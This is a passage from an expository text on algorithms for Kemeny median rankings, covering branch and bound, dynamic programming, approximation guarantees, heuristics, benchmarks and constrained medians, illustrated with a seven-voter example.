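A *branch and bound* search decides one pair at a time and abandons a partial ranking once no completion of it can beat the best complete ranking found. The search needs a lower bound on the total distance, and the simplest is the sum of the smaller count for each pair. Davenport and Kalagnanam, in *A Computational Study of the Kemeny Rule for Preference Aggregation*, raise this bound by finding majority cycles that share no pair and adding the smallest margin from each.

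For the seven voters, the smaller counts add up to 12, which is a lower bound on the total distance. The two cycles of three share the pair b and c, so only one of them can add to the bound. Its smallest margin is 1, which raises the bound to 13.

The search follows the largest undecided majority first. It puts a above d, then c above b, then b above a, breaking the tie between margins of 3 in that order. These three decisions imply the rest of the ranking cbad, whose total distance is 14. The search then goes back and tries the opposite of each decision:

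- a above b overrules a margin of 3, so the total is at least 15;
- b above c also overrules a margin of 3, so the total is again at least 15;
- d above a overrules a margin of 7, so the total is at least 19.

None of these can beat 14, so cbad is the median.

In 2009, Monjardet and colleagues reported that one such program took about a second on profiles imitating real data, with 100 candidates and 25 voters. It took about 1,000 seconds on random tournaments of 36 candidates with every margin equal to 1. The time depends far more on how much the voters agree than on the number of candidates. Checking every ranking of 20 candidates at a billion per second would take 77 years.

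### Dynamic programming

Both methods above can take extremely long on an unlucky profile. *Dynamic programming* gives a firm limit, at the price of a great deal of memory. It relies on the fact that the top part of a median ranking is a median ranking of its own members. For each set S of candidates, let K(S) be the smallest total distance when only the members of S take part. If x is last in S, every voter who prefers x to another member disagrees with that comparison. So

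K(S) = the minimum, over all x in S, of K(S without x) + the sum of N(x, y) over the other members y.

One starts with single candidates, for which K is zero, and works up to the full set. The last step for the seven voters is:

| Last candidate | Best order of the others | Their total distance | Added by the last candidate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | cbd | 8 | 2 + 4 + 7 = 13 | 21 |
| b | adc | 6 | 5 + 2 + 5 = 12 | 18 |
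| c | bad | 4 | 3 + 5 + 3 = 11 | 15 |
| d | cba | 8 | 0 + 2 + 4 = 6 | 14 |

Twenty candidates have 1,048,576 subsets, which any computer can handle. Thirty have about a billion and forty about a trillion, so this method is best for the small groups left after splitting.

### Ballots that are close together

When the ballots are similar, most of these subsets are irrelevant. Let d be the average distance between two voters' ballots. At least one ballot has an average distance of at most d to the others, so a median's average distance to the ballots is also at most d. Moving a candidate by s places takes at least s swaps of neighbours, so a candidate's place in any median differs from its average place on the ballots by at most d.

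This restricts which candidates can be in the top i places. Those whose average place is at most i − d must be among them, and those whose average place is above i + d cannot be. The remaining candidates all lie between places i − 2d and i + 2d in a median order, so there are at most 4d + 1 of them. For each i, the dynamic programme therefore needs to consider at most 2^(4d + 1) subsets. With d = 2 and 1,000 candidates, that is at most 512,000 subsets in total.

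Algorithms like this are called *fixed-parameter* algorithms, because the number of steps grows steeply with d but not with the number of candidates. Betzler and colleagues developed several for the Kemeny rule. They are practical only when the ballots are very similar. For the seven voters, d is about 2.6, which doesn't rule out any position for a candidate when there are only four. In the Mallows model with a fixed accuracy, d also grows with the number of candidates.

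### Rankings with a guarantee

An *approximation algorithm* is a fast method whose result is never worse than the best one by more than a known factor. The simplest is to choose the ballot with the smallest total distance to the others. Let M be a median with total distance K. For any two ballots P and Q, the triangle inequality gives

d(P, Q) ≤ d(P, M) + d(M, Q).

Adding up this bound over all ordered pairs of different voters counts each ballot's distance to M 2(n − 1) times, so the ballots' total distances add up to at most 2(n − 1)K and average at most (2 − 2/n)K. The best ballot is no worse than the average, so its total distance is within a factor of 2 of the minimum. With three voters, the factor is 4/3, although finding the exact median is NP-hard.

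This argument holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. But it uses only one voter's ballot, and when there are many candidates, that ballot may contain many mistakes that the other voters' ballots could correct.

Ailon, Charikar and Newman proposed *sorting by random pivots*, which combines the votes. The method picks a random candidate as the pivot, puts the candidates who beat it above and the rest below, and repeats this within each part. For the seven voters, choosing b as the first pivot gives cbad, choosing a or d gives badc, and choosing c gives adcb. The average total distance is (14 + 15 + 15 + 18)/4 = 15.5.

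On average, the ranking's total distance is also at most twice the minimum. The method overrules the majority between two candidates only if the pivot that separates them forms a majority cycle with them. While all three are still together, each is equally likely to be the pivot, so each of the cycle's three majorities is equally likely to be overruled. As in the two-thirds argument, these majorities total at most 2n votes, while any ranking disagrees with at least n votes on the same three pairs. The method ranks all other pairs as the majority prefers, which disagrees with the fewest possible votes.

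Ailon and colleagues improved the factor to 11/7 by taking the better of this ranking and the best ballot. The factor falls to 4/3 when the fractional solution of the linear programme is used to decide which side of the pivot each candidate goes on.

Footrule medians, which are easy to find, are within a factor of 2 as well. By Diaconis and Graham's inequalities,

total distance of the footrule median ≤ its total footrule ≤ total footrule of M ≤ 2K.

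Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved that ordering candidates by Borda score gives a total distance at most 5 times the minimum. In the voting case, let k be the average distance from M to a ballot. The average footrule from M to a ballot is at most 2k, so the candidates' places in M differ from their average places on the ballots by at most 2k in total. The Borda order is the ranking whose places are closest to these averages, so its places also differ from them by at most 2k in total. The footrule between M and the Borda order is therefore at most 4k, and so is their disagreement distance. By the triangle inequality, the average distance from the Borda order to a ballot is at most 4k + k = 5k.

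*Copeland's method*, which orders the candidates by their number of pairwise wins, gives a ranking whose total distance is at most 4 times the minimum. The table shows how these methods perform on the seven ballots.

| Method | Guarantee | Possible rankings | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ballot | 2 − 2/n | cbad | 14 |
| Random pivots | 2 on average | cbad, badc, adcb | 14, 15, 18 |
| Footrule median | 2 | cbad, bacd, abcd | 14, 16, 19 |
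| Pairwise wins | 4 | badc, bacd, abdc, abcd | 15, 16, 18, 19 |
| Borda order | 5 | abcd | 19 |

The worst of these has a total distance only 36 per cent above the minimum, but abcd ranks the median's first choice third. An order can therefore be close to the minimum total distance and still have a different winner from the median.

### An approximation scheme

*How to rank with few errors* (Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy, 2007) gives a *polynomial-time approximation scheme* for the problem. For any fixed ε above zero, the algorithm finds a ranking in polynomial time whose total distance is at most (1 + ε)K, where K is the minimum.

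The approximation scheme starts with a ranking from one of the simpler methods and improves it by moving single candidates. If the total distance is still a sizeable fraction of all the pairwise judgements, a method based on sampling is accurate enough, because its error is a tiny fraction of those judgements. If the total distance is small, the ranking must be nearly right. Cutting it at a random place then puts few candidates on the wrong side, so the algorithm can treat the two parts separately. The number of steps grows so fast as the allowed error ε shrinks that the scheme is mainly of theoretical interest. For the Ulam distance, by contrast, no such scheme exists unless P = NP.

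### Agreement and disagreement

The same ranking maximizes agreement and minimizes disagreement, but the two aims differ when the ranking is only approximated. For any ranking, either it or its reverse agrees with at least half of the judgements, so the better of the two achieves at least half the maximum agreement. Monjardet and colleagues point out that no such argument works for disagreement, because the minimum can be tiny compared with the number of judgements.

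An approximation guarantee for disagreement is stronger than one for agreement. The median agrees with at least as many judgements as it disagrees with, so a ranking whose disagreement is within 10 per cent of the minimum loses at most 10 per cent of the maximum agreement. A guarantee for agreement does not limit disagreement in the same way. Suppose 100 voters rank ten candidates almost identically, and the median disagrees with only 45 of their 4,500 pairwise judgements. A ranking that agrees with half of the judgements achieves 50.5 per cent of the maximum agreement but has 2,250 disagreements, fifty times the minimum.

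One can also measure only the overruled margins, leaving out the minority votes that every ranking must contradict. For the seven voters, badc has a total distance 7 per cent above the minimum, but the sum of the margins it overrules is 50 per cent above its minimum. One has to check which quantity each published guarantee refers to before comparing two of them.

The *linear ordering problem* asks for the same kind of ordering when the entries of the table can be any numbers, not just vote counts. Fagiolo, Baioletti and Santucci (2026), in *Linear Ordering Problem*, note that the problem is APX-complete, which rules out an approximation scheme unless P = NP. Median orders are easier to approximate because the two vote counts for each pair add up to the number of voters.

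### Heuristics and benchmarks

A *heuristic* is not guaranteed to find the best ranking but often does. Most heuristics start with some ranking and keep moving candidates as long as the total distance falls. This can end in a *local optimum*, a ranking that no single move improves even though a better one exists. The more elaborate heuristics differ mainly in how they escape local optima. *Noising methods* add random errors to the calculated gains, so that they sometimes accept a move that increases the total distance, and gradually reduce the errors to zero.

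Monjardet and colleagues report a test on 5,790 tournaments with up to 100 candidates. The noising method found an exact solution for 5,784 of them on its first run, in negligible time, and solved the other six on a second run. The heuristic by itself does not prove that a ranking is optimal, but combining it with a lower bound limits how far the ranking can be from the minimum. For the seven voters, cbad has a total distance of 14 and the lower bound is 13, so cbad is within 8 per cent of the minimum, which is much better than any of the general approximation factors.

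For larger problems, researchers often do not know the minimum. The standard test collection for the linear ordering problem has 685 tables, and Fagiolo and colleagues list proven optima for only 206. None of the collection's 75 tables made from random rankings of 100 to 200 candidates has a proven optimum.

Fagiolo and colleagues compared two leading heuristics, CD-RVNS and MA-EDM, on new tables of economic data, running each 30 times per table. CD-RVNS repeatedly takes apart a local optimum and rebuilds it, while MA-EDM keeps a varied population of local optima. On 28 tables of size 49, both almost always reached the same value. CD-RVNS was significantly better on 29 of the 49 tables with 89 to 176 products and worse on 4. With 300 items, MA-EDM was better on 46 of 49 tables. The reference in these comparisons was the best value either heuristic found, so both could have missed the true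 optimum.

Finding one optimal order may not be enough. Fagiolo and colleagues cite an earlier study of 50 economic tables in which every table had more than one optimal order and 21 had more than 500,000. They therefore modified both heuristics to keep a list of five, ten or fifteen rankings. When a heuristic finds a new local optimum and the list is full, it removes the worst ranking. If several tie for worst, it removes the one closest to another ranking on the list, to keep the list varied. For an election, such a list would show which parts of the result depend on a tie-break.

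Another approach splits the candidates even when no exact split exists. It orders them by pairwise wins, cuts any group that is too large into manageable pieces, and solves each piece exactly. Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, tested this on random profiles of 50 candidates in which voters were right on 52.6 per cent of pairs. With twenty voters and pieces of up to 16 candidates, plain cutting found a median for 50 of 100 profiles. Settling as many pairs as possible before cutting raised this to all 100. With five voters, the figures were only 22 and 26, and the total distance averaged about 1.5 per cent above the minimum.

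### Medians with imposed comparisons

Sometimes the order of certain pairs is fixed in advance. Phung and Hamel give the example of laboratory tests that rank genes or proteins with some error. Later research may establish that one step of a process must come before another, and repeating the tests would be expensive. The task is then to find, among the rankings that respect the new facts, the one with the smallest total distance to the old results.

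This *constrained median* can be far from every ordinary median, and applying the earlier rules requires care. The argument for settling a pair, for instance, is that moving a candidate would reduce the total distance. This argument fails if the move breaks an imposed comparison, so Phung and Hamel's version of the rule first excludes such moves.

A version of Copeland's method also handles imposed comparisons. Each candidate gets a point for every candidate it must precede and for every candidate it beats, except those that must precede it. Ordering the candidates by points gives a ranking whose total distance is at most 4 times that of the constrained median when the data are ballots, and at most 9 times for general weighted tournaments, which may not come from any set of rankings.

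However, the resulting ranking may violate the imposed comparisons. Suppose every voter submits abcd, but d must come above a. Candidates a and b get two points each, and c and d get one each, so a still ranks above d. If ties are broken alphabetically, the result is abcd, at distance 0 from every ballot, while every ranking that puts d above a is at distance 3 or more. The guarantee still holds because it only limits the total distance and does not require the ranking to satisfy the imposed comparisons.

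Two slower versions always respect the imposed comparisons. Both first solve the linear programme with fractional values, setting p(x, y) = 1 whenever x must precede y. The transitivity constraints then force p(x, z) to be at least p(y, z) for every other candidate z. The first version ranks candidates by the sum of their values, so x scores at least one point more than y and is placed ahead of it. When the data are ballots, the resulting ranking has a total distance at most 4 times that of the constrained median. The second version rounds the values to 0 or 1 before adding them, which also respects the comparisons but raises the proven factor to 8.
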